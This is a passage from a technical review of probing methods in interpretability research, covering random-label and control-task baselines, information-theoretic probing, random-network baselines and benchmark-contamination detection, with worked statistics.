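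*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses random labels in this way as one check on a method for detecting whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions. Braun writes that a positive result usually points to a leak in how the activations are standardised or how the data are split. Computing means and standard deviations over the whole dataset is bad practice. By the proof above, however, it cannot lift the average score on shuffled labels above chance, because it doesn't use the labels.

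Whether the control detects a leak also depends on what the researcher shuffles. In medical data, many recordings can come from one patient, and a probe may recognise the patient rather than the disease. If the labels are shuffled recording by recording, the patient's recordings no longer share a label, so recognising the patient doesn't help. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled labels between participants instead, so the control could have scored above chance if one participant's recordings had ended up in both the training and test sets.

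*To See or To Please* probably contains a case that independent shuffling would hide. In the earliest layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe for black images had a balanced accuracy of 0.19. Chance is 0.5, so the probe was reliably wrong, although the paper calls its score chance. A likely explanation is that image information has not yet reached the text at that layer. The two versions of each question, with and without the photograph, would then have identical hidden states but opposite labels, and a probe that memorises one version in training would mislabel the other in testing. Shuffling each label independently would break this pairing of opposite labels and return the score to 0.5. The overlap between training and test questions lowers the probe's score, so it doesn't explain the near-perfect scores in later layers.

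Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much scores vary by chance, which is useful for small datasets. The EEG paper tested whether probes on pretrained models of brain recordings can distinguish diagnoses. For Alzheimer's disease against frontotemporal dementia, a probe on the model REVE had an AUROC of 0.670. In 100 shuffles the scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the result was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.099). For Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, a probe on REVE scored 0.860, with a p-value of 0.0099, the smallest that 100 shuffles can give.

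### On the training set, the same control always fails

A probe scored on its own training examples has the opposite problem. The information theorist Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Take $N$ points in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. If the classifier has $d$ adjustable weights, counting the intercept, the number of two-class labellings it can fit perfectly is

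$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

In a plane, $d$ is 3. A line can separate three points under all 8 labellings, and four points under 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. In general, the classifier can fit every labelling when $N\le d$ and exactly half of them when $N=2d$.

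A linear probe on a layer with 1,280 units has 1,281 weights, so it can fit any labelling of up to 1,281 examples and half of all labellings of 2,562. With fewer than 1,281 examples, perfect training accuracy is guaranteed for both real and shuffled labels, so it is no evidence that the layer represents anything.

*To See or To Please* reduced its hidden states to 128 components before fitting a probe to about 800 examples each time. A linear probe with 129 weights can fit almost none of the possible labellings of 800 points. This makes the real result a little more impressive, but it does not affect the random-label score, which would have averaged 0.5 with any number of components.

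The brain-scan paper plotted its network's training and test loss with shuffled scores. The training loss kept falling while the test loss moved towards chance. Any sufficiently flexible model will do this, so neither curve is much evidence about brains.

### Labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from these vectors with about 97% accuracy. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe might just identify the word "dog" from its vector and output the memorised label "noun".

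Their control task gives every word a random part of speech:

1. List all the distinct words in the corpus, known as word types. "Dog" is one type, however often it occurs.
2. For each type, draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere, including in the test set.
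4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the score on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Memorising now helps on held-out data, because a probe that learned the tag of "dog" from one sentence can apply it in another. If a share $r$ of the test words also occurs in the training data, and guessing succeeds with probability $c$, the best possible control accuracy is

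$$r+(1-r)\,c$$

For example, the ceiling is 95% when $r=0.9$ and $c=0.5$. A probe can score anywhere between chance and this ceiling, depending on how easily it can identify individual words and memorise their tags.

The control gave very different results for probes that were almost equally accurate on the real task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
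|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The larger neural probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the single-layer probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 12 points on the random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was then the most popular way to regularize probes, did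 not reliably raise selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly raised both neural probes' accuracy on the random tags.

Hewitt and Liang also found that the neural probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They suggest that the neural probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" to make a distinction that ELMo itself may not represent.

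High control accuracy shows that a probe could memorise words, but not that it did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang cite work from 2017 which found that image classifiers can fit random labels and still generalise well when trained on real ones. Low selectivity therefore leaves the result ambiguous. High selectivity is more informative, because a probe that memorises poorly must get its accuracy from something that different words share.

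Selectivities for different tasks are not directly comparable. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules for choosing the parent: the word itself, the first word or the last word. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Choosing among three fixed rules may be easier than parsing a sentence, so the negative value doesn't prove that the probe relied on memorisation in the real task.

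Nor does selectivity provide evidence about individual neurons, since rotating the activations changes neither of the two accuracies for a rotation-invariant probe.

### Which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better?

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A neural probe with one hidden layer showed the same reversal, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.0% and selectivities of 4.5 and 8.8 on ELMo's first and second layers.

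Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from this rather than from a better representation of grammar. The control accuracies support this explanation. The linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task in the first layer and 65.2% in the second.

However, the result does not show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. If two layers represented parts of speech equally well but one had lost some information about word identity, that one would have higher selectivity solely because of the loss. Selectivity is easier to interpret when a researcher compares several probes on one layer, because the probes all receive the same information.

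Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective than the first for all their probes, but in their results for grammatical parents, the simplest probe was more selective in the first layer (6.7) than in the second (6.2).

### When every input occurs only once

The control task works because words recur. If no test input appears in the training data, $r$ is zero and the best possible control accuracy is $c$, which is chance. Giving each input a fixed random label is then the same as shuffling labels, and selectivity is accuracy minus a constant.

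Many later papers use the term without this condition. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict from two countries' names whether they share a border. For their control task, they randomly shuffled the answers across the country pairs. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are the original accuracies minus about 0.5. Memorisation could have helped if they had instead assigned each country to a random region and labelled two countries as neighbours when their regions matched. A probe that recognises countries could then learn the regions from some pairs and apply them to others.

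*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. The paper says that a probe can beat chance on this task only through its own capacity, and takes a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that its main result does not come from the choice of probe. But if each question occurs only once, even a probe with unlimited capacity will average 25% on the control, so a selectivity of 25 points only means that accuracy on the real task is about 50%.

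*Refit the Probe* also reports selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang. Its networks process sequences with a new label at each step, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. This is more careful than shuffling every label separately because it preserves each label's frequency at each position. On a nested-bracket task, predicting from position alone gives an accuracy of 0.2423, and the control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432. However, the design would produce those averages in any network.

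*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also uses the looser definition. It defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs and recommends that researchers report one, but it doesn't say that the same input has to recur with the same label. A reader who follows the survey on a dataset of unique prompts will get chance accuracy on the control task, and therefore high selectivity whenever the probe is accurate on the original task, however large the probe is.

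By contrast, Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, kept the original design. They assigned a random tag to each word type in six languages and probed seven language models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for five languages, but not for Igbo, so the control did sometimes fail. They point out that the control does not apply to whole-sentence tasks, such as classifying news articles by topic, so for those they compared the models with an untrained network.

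### Is the probe extracting or learning?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind selectivity. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation vector $R$, meaning the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

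$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on new data, both measured in bits. If there are two equally common tags, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If a probe then has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations hold at least 0.7 bits of information about the tag, and a better probe with a loss of 0.2 bits raises the bound to 0.8 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, because a probe that "learns the task" has found more of the information that was already in the activations.

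They replace control tasks with control functions, which change the activations instead of the labels. One such function gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, which removes the influence of the sentence. They call the information this removes the gain. In "love is blind", for instance, only the context shows that "love" is a noun. For part-of-speech tags, they estimated that BERT, another 2018 language model, held more information than the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, BERT held more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative task for probing, since the word alone is nearly enough to determine the tag.

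Pimentel and colleagues' control function is a useful comparison because a network can pass or fail it. Their argument against selectivity is weaker, because mutual information is almost the same for every network. They prove that if a network gives different sentences different vectors, as nearly any network does, then its activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the original text. This would usually hold for an untrained network too, so true mutual information cannot show that training taught a network any grammar. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang were trying to measure by restricting the probe.

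Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. Rearranging the same quantities gives

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A probe can have a low loss because the activations are informative or because it has learned to use them well.

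They also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, apart from terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This is true of shuffled labels, but not of a control task once a researcher has drawn the tags, because each tag then depends on the word, and the activations encode the word. If the tags and activations were independent, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would have scored at chance instead of 71.2%.

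The experiments do not make up for this gap. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, and the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this agreement high because it is similar to that between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations were also below 0.2. With correlations this low, researchers could easily pick different probes depending on which criterion they used.

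*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort of extraction directly. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the message must also contain enough information for the receiver to reconstruct the probe. One way to do this is to train the probe only on labels already sent, so the labels it needs to learn from take many bits to send.

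Memorisation takes many bits under this scheme. If a control task assigns 45 equally likely tags to 10,000 word types, the tags contain $10{,}000\times\log_2 45$, or about 54,900 bits. No probe can encode them in fewer bits on average, however accurate it eventually becomes. Real tags can take fewer bits because one regularity, such as the ending "-ly" on many adverbs, covers many words at once. Voita and Titov say their approach therefore doesn't require tuning the probe's size. They tested it on the part-of-speech control task with the default two-layer neural probe, whose selectivity had been only 4.2 on ELMo's first layer.

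Description length does not rescue the shuffled-label control. A thousand shuffled labels from two balanced classes cost about 1,000 bits with any network's activations.

### A probe that gave contradictory results

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control task accuracy depends considerably on the network being probed. This conflicts with Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task, which implies that control accuracy should not depend much on the network.

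Their probe is not a separate classifier. They put trainable vectors in front of the input to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and adjusted those vectors until the model itself produced the right tag, without changing the model's weights. They expected this method to learn little on its own. To check, they compared it with two ordinary probes, using both a control task and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

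| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Control task, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods because it learned the random tags best. On the random network it looked like the best method, because its accuracy barely exceeded the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag. All three methods learned the random tags more easily from the trained network than from the random one. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

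This fits Hewitt and Liang's data, where the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in one ELMo layer and 65.2% in another. Training can make words easier to tell apart, and any method that recognises words can then memorise their tags.

The low scores on the random network are not clear evidence that prompting learns little by itself. The trainable vectors influence the computation in every layer, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random network may prevent them from being trained successfully. If so, the probe failed there for a reason that doesn't apply to the trained model. With a trained network, the probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which shows that it can memorise a great deal.

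### Building a control around a specific shortcut

Word identity was the obvious shortcut for part-of-speech tagging. Other tasks have different shortcuts, and a control has to let the probe use the one relevant to the task being tested.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Probes could predict this from the hidden state, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But states from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might only have detected the state's position in the reasoning.

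One of the two controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. If 30% of states at position 10 and 10% at position 100 led to correct answers, shuffling preserved those rates, so a probe could still benefit from knowing the position. These control probes had average AUROCs of 0.552 and 0.532, which left selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

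The other control, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's, gave each position one fixed random label, so a probe could succeed by memorising positions. Probes scored higher on it, at 0.615 and 0.599, and selectivity fell to 0.221 and 0.197. One probe, Qwen's on a task about judging causes, failed because it scored 0.524 on the real labels, 0.021 below its control.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether a probe trained on one task works on a different one. They recognised that the fixed-label control would be useless for this question because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another, so the control would score at chance regardless. They used only the within-position shuffle for this test, and selectivity averaged 0.145 and 0.123.

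Besides position, a probe could use question difficulty as a shortcut. If some questions are easier than others, states from their reasoning may succeed more often at every position. Shuffling labels between questions removes this pattern, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would also have positive selectivity. Testing for this shortcut would require comparing successful and unsuccessful states within the same question.

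Another approach is to test how well a classifier does without the network's internal computations. Yu and colleagues, whose probes for intention and obligation were discussed under random projection, also trained a classifier on strings of three to five characters from the scenario text. Unlike their shuffled-label control, this classifier could have matched the probes, which would have suggested that the wording of the scenarios was enough to predict the labels.

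Braun develops this idea for benchmark contamination, where the aim is to tell whether a model's activations distinguish questions it may have seen in training from questions it has not. The two sets may also differ in topic, length or style, and a probe will use any such difference. Braun therefore trains a comparison classifier on everything he can measure without the model's deeper layers, including character strings, text length, averaged word embeddings and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. The probe's improvement over this classifier is the natural measure of contamination.

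In simulations with no contamination, a test using that measure at the best layer wrongly found contamination 3% of the time when the comparison classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 features, and 98.8% with 1,200. Adding features made the comparison look more thorough, but the classifier had too few examples to learn from them, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. This made the probe appear to do better than surface features allowed.

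Braun's solution is to compare layers with one another. He multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to zero. The comparison classifier's accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{accuracy}_\ell-\text{comparison})=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{accuracy}_\ell$$

Surface differences can be easier to detect in some layers than in others, so Braun also subtracts the pattern found when comparing two groups of unseen questions. In simulation, this kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%. On real models, the estimate of that pattern varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results he tested against. His only significant finding had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the correction as exact, which rose to 0.0745 when he included its uncertainty. He reports no evidence of contamination,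 even in models deliberately trained on the test questions.

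## Probing random networks, and how this compares with control tasks

Unlike a control task, which replaces the labels, a random-network baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then compares its accuracy with that of the probe on the trained network. If the probe on the trained network does no better, its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned anything about the property during training. Probes on random networks often score far above chance, because these networks preserve a lot of information about their inputs.

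### What survives without training

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token. With random weights, these vectors have no meaning, but a token still gets the same vector every time it appears. Two random vectors in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a probe can tell tokens apart. By Cover's formula from the previous section, a linear probe on 1,280 units could memorise which of a thousand words are nouns even if the language model was never trained.

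A word's vector in a random network also depends on its context. In a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens. With typical starting weights, it takes a nearly equal average over all the tokens available to a given token, and adds a random linear transformation of that average to the token's own vector. The vector for "good" therefore differs between "not good" and "very good". Many models also add a vector for each position, which identifies the position even when its values are random. A recurrent network doesn't need position vectors, because it processes one word at a time and multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step, so a word's effect on the final state depends on how long ago it appeared.

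Nonlinearities add combinations of features. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, no linear probe on the two numbers can get all four cases right. But suppose they first pass through four neurons that replace negative totals with zero:

| *a* | *b* | Neuron 1: *a* + *b* | Neuron 2: *a* − *b* | Neuron 3: *b* − *a* | Neuron 4: −*a* − *b* |
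|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding neurons 2 and 3 now gives the XOR of the two features. Subtracting both neurons from neuron 1 and halving the result gives the AND.

A wide random layer has many neurons with each of these sign patterns, so a probe can often find the same sums there. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for ANDs in a single layer with Gaussian random weights, when only a few inputs are active at once. If the layer is wide enough, a linear readout can almost certainly recover the AND of every pair of inputs to within a chosen error. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many neurons, because the other active inputs add noise that the readout must average out.

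Training can remove information that a random network would keep. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) gave language models a blend of word vectors, such as 50% "red", 25% "green" and 25% "blue", and followed it through the layers. Trained models distorted the blend more and more with depth. In five randomly initialised copies of each architecture, the blend stayed much closer to a weighted average. We therefore shouldn't expect every trained network to score higher than a random one.

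### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers use several procedures, which leave different things in place:

| Procedure | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw all the weights afresh | Architecture, token identity, position, some context | Everything learned |
| Shuffle the values within each trained weight matrix | The same, plus the sizes of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights |
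| Keep the trained word vectors and randomise the layers above | The same as a fresh draw, plus what training taught the model about each word | What the trained layers do with context |
| Replace each activation vector with random numbers | Only what the researcher ties the numbers to, such as the word | All other information about the input |

Shuffling keeps any unusually large weights, which a fresh draw would not contain, so it is useful when those weights might produce an effect by themselves. Each row of a matrix needs its own random order, because applying one order to every row of a table of word vectors only rearranges the coordinates and leaves all the distances between words the same.

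If the claim is about how a network processes context, the baseline should keep the trained word vectors. Otherwise, information already in those vectors is attributed to the upper layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices. Probes for parts of speech were 91.3% accurate on the word vectors alone, 95.7% after a random layer and 97.8% after the trained first layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 points gained from context. For labelling phrases, the accuracies were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so random mixing accounted for only 1.7 of the 10.5 points gained.

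One random network is rarely enough for a baseline. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found that the scores of two random draws of the same model differed by 0.030 on average. In the worst case, one draw scored 0.857 and another 0.741. A trained model that beats a single random draw by 0.03 may have done so only because that draw happened to score low.

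### Untrained networks that nearly matched trained ones

In 2018, *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) compared trained and untrained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. All of them started from the same pretrained word vectors. The most successful design was an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's highest value. The table gives probe accuracies for this design, untrained and after training on English–French translation, and for a simple average of the word vectors:

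| Property | Averaged word vectors (%) | Untrained encoder (%) | Encoder trained to translate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which word from a list the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether the subject is plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level grammatical structure | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
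| Whether one word is an intruder | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

An 89.5% accuracy on tense is weak evidence that translation teaches grammar to a network, because averaging the word vectors is almost as good. Most verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense, so the probe can predict it without identifying the main verb. The result on top-level structure is better evidence of learning, since training added ten points. Training on translation also made individual words much harder to recover.

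The baseline score depends heavily on the architecture. An untrained LSTM that kept only its final state scored 49.8% on swapped words, which is chance, while the version in the table scored 70.6%. The untrained network therefore has to match the trained one in details such as how it combines words.

The result on the intruder task is harder to explain. The intruder could be anywhere in the sentence, so position should not help, yet the untrained encoder scored 73.3%. The paper attributes this to biases in the architecture. Seven of the eight encoders of this design, including the untrained one, scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, so training on translation, parsing or predicting neighbouring sentences hardly changed the score.

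Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed an LSTM whose weights were all random, including its word vectors. Its scores were within 3 percentage points of the best trained model's on parts of speech, and within 8 on a set of 1,327 more detailed grammatical tags. They suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words, and tested this in two ways.

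They first cut the probe's training data to 1%, or about 500 sentences. Probes on the random network then scored below those on every trained model, and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the detailed tags. They then trained probes to identify nearby words from a hidden state. Probes on the random network did better than those on any trained one, so its hidden states held the information a probe would need to memorise word combinations.

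Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found similar results on practical tasks such as classifying reviews and questions. They built three kinds of random encoder on top of pretrained word vectors. Across ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points behind InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which took about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word vectors.

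The number of dimensions explains part of this. Averaging 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5% on question classification, while a random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore argue that a baseline should have as many dimensions as the encoder it is compared with. If the encoder averages the projected vectors, the extra dimensions add no information, because averaging them gives the same result as projecting the average. Taking the maximum in each dimension is nonlinear, so it can create features that a linear probe could not compute from the average.

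Random networks remain competitive in some fields. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, they equalled or beat pretrained ones for three of six models on classifying sleep stages, three of six on classifying emotions and two of five on imagined movements. Pretraining helped five of six models detect the brain's response to a stimulus. Zhang and Bowman's remedy of using less probe data did not work here. With 10% of the labels, the gap shifted in favor of pretraining by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases, and in three of those the pretrained model still wasn't ahead.

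The gap is clearer in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches language models for small groups of coordinates that respond to one concept. Average scores (chance is 0.5) were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random copies. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors. But if the word vectors were random too, related words would not have been especially similar. Selecting the best of thousands of coordinates may have raised the scores instead.

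### Do language models represent XORs by accident?

A scrambled language model was central to a 2024 dispute about whether language models represent XORs. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks tested the claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of any two features they represent, even when they have no use for it. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", added negated versions, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The XOR is true of statements that begin with "Alice" or contain "not", but not both. Marks expected probes to fail on it, but in LLaMA-2-13B their accuracy was nearly perfect.

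Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature *a* on data where *b* is always false. On that data, *a* and *a* XOR *b* always have the same value, so the labels fit both equally well. When *b* is true, they have opposite values. Marks argued that if both were equally prominent in the activations, the probe would learn a mixture of the two and be 50% accurate on data where *b* is true. Real probes usually generalise better than that.

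Marks tested whether so many layers of nonlinearity could produce XORs by chance, as the four neurons did above. He shuffled every weight matrix in LLaMA-2-13B along its last dimension and trained the probes again. The new probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a token's vector is the same wherever it occurs. Their accuracy on the XOR was no higher than 75%, which a probe can reach by detecting "Alice or not", since that gives the right answer in three of the four cases. Marks concluded that chance did not explain the XORs in the trained model.

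This was an informative use of a random network, since the scrambled model could have matched the trained one. But there are several reasons for caution:

- **Few examples.** Each probe had about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 activations per statement. A probe could fail to find an XOR with so little data even if the activations contained it.
- **Missing components.** Marks repeated the test with 10,000 examples of a different kind. Probes on the scrambled network then did badly on one of the two component features, namely whether the second-last token was "true" or "false". If a network has lost a component, it cannot expose the XOR either, so its failure says little about accidental XORs.
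- **Lost redundancy.** A commenter passed artificial features through ten random layers. Probes could not find the XORs when each feature appeared once in the input, but they could when it appeared many times. Trained networks often store information redundantly, and scrambling may destroy this.
- **Weaker replications.** Another commenter, using a different model, got over 90% on each component but at most 75% on their XOR, and described the result as low-confidence. In the small model Pythia-70m, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training.

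Hänni and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict the scrambled-LLaMA result, since a network that exposes two features and their AND also exposes their XOR:

$$a\oplus b=a+b-2(a\wedge b)$$

But the theorem concerns neurons immediately after a wide random layer, while Marks probed the residual stream of a deep network. The theorem also proves only that a good readout exists, not that a probe will find it from 2,400 examples.

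*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) supports the idea that random features are enough in principle. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three active at a time. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readout weights, and training that layer reduced the error only by a constant factor.

The paper also explains how XORs could be readable without ruining other probes. In its simplified model of the network, the squared readout weights add up to about 46 for a single feature and 267 for an XOR. An L2 penalty is therefore nearly six times as large for the XOR, so a probe that could use either will rely more on the single feature. Newgas notes that an L1 penalty can sometimes have the opposite effect.

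Even if the scrambled result is right, the XORs that probes find in LLaMA may be side effects of other computations. One commenter suggested that the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, because the same attention heads help to carry both, and that a probe could exploit the difference. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that probes combine weak signals from many features the model computes for other reasons. Scrambling removes the useful computations along with their side effects, so it cannot distinguish these explanations from the possibility that LLaMA learned to compute XORs because they are useful.

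### Sentiment in a random BERT

To demonstrate the problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* passed 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activation vectors over each review. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The paper proposes testing every finding against randomised models, using the p-value formula from the first section. It first compared how well sentiment could be predicted from pretrained BERT and from 20 random initialisations, using 1,000 reviews. Every pretrained layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. In the same test on parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. The paper also probed Pythia-160m for the locations of named places, and randomised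 everything except the word vectors. The word vectors alone held some geographical information, but the trained model's final layers clearly beat the randomised versions.

The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds because the test used only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If just one random network matches the pretrained model, it rises to 2/21, or 0.095, which is not significant. The pretrained model's advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers, so the model may have been better without passing the test.

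The test also needs the correction that was missing in the salmon study. BERT-base has twelve layers, and testing each at the 5% level gives twelve chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, requires a p-value below 0.0042. That takes at least 239 random networks, so no layer could pass with 20. Testing against fully reinitialised networks limits how often dead-salmon artefacts occur, although the paper says that none can remain. A random network compared with 20 others will beat them all about once in 21 tries.

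### When the baseline is too easy or too hard to beat

For some properties, a probe on a random network is certain to score at chance. A random network has no information about whether Calgary is in Canada, so a probe on it cannot judge new statements about cities. Marks's probes for truth failed on the scrambled LLaMA, as expected. If a probe succeeds on the trained model, training must have contributed something, and this is clear without the baseline. The control is vacuous for the question of whether the probe detects truth or, say, how often people make such statements, because a probe on a random network would fail either way.

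Random vectors can have the same problem. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise relations between words, such as "bird" being a more general term than "robin". Their control gave each token a random vector, and no word in the test set appeared in training, so the control probe could learn only how common each relation was. Subtracting its score is a reasonable correction for unequal class sizes, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts in the words themselves. A language model with random weights would be a harder test, because if it splits "blackbird" into "black" and "bird", a probe might recognise the relation to "bird" from the shared piece.

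For other properties, the baseline is too demanding. Individual words often reveal a review's sentiment, and a random BERT preserves them. A trained model may represent sentiment clearly and rely on it, yet score little higher. Suppose individual words reveal the sentiment of 95% of reviews and the rest depend on context, as in "not bad at all". A random network that can only guess on the rest will score 97.5%, so even a perfect model beats it by just 2.5 points. On the context-dependent reviews alone, the gap would be 50 points.

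Choosing such examples is therefore better than concluding that the trained model has learned nothing. Researchers can also limit the probe's training data, as Zhang and Bowman did, or measure description length. Or they can compare the probe with a classifier built from surface features, as Braun does, which shows more directly what can be predicted from the input alone. Braun notes that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked.

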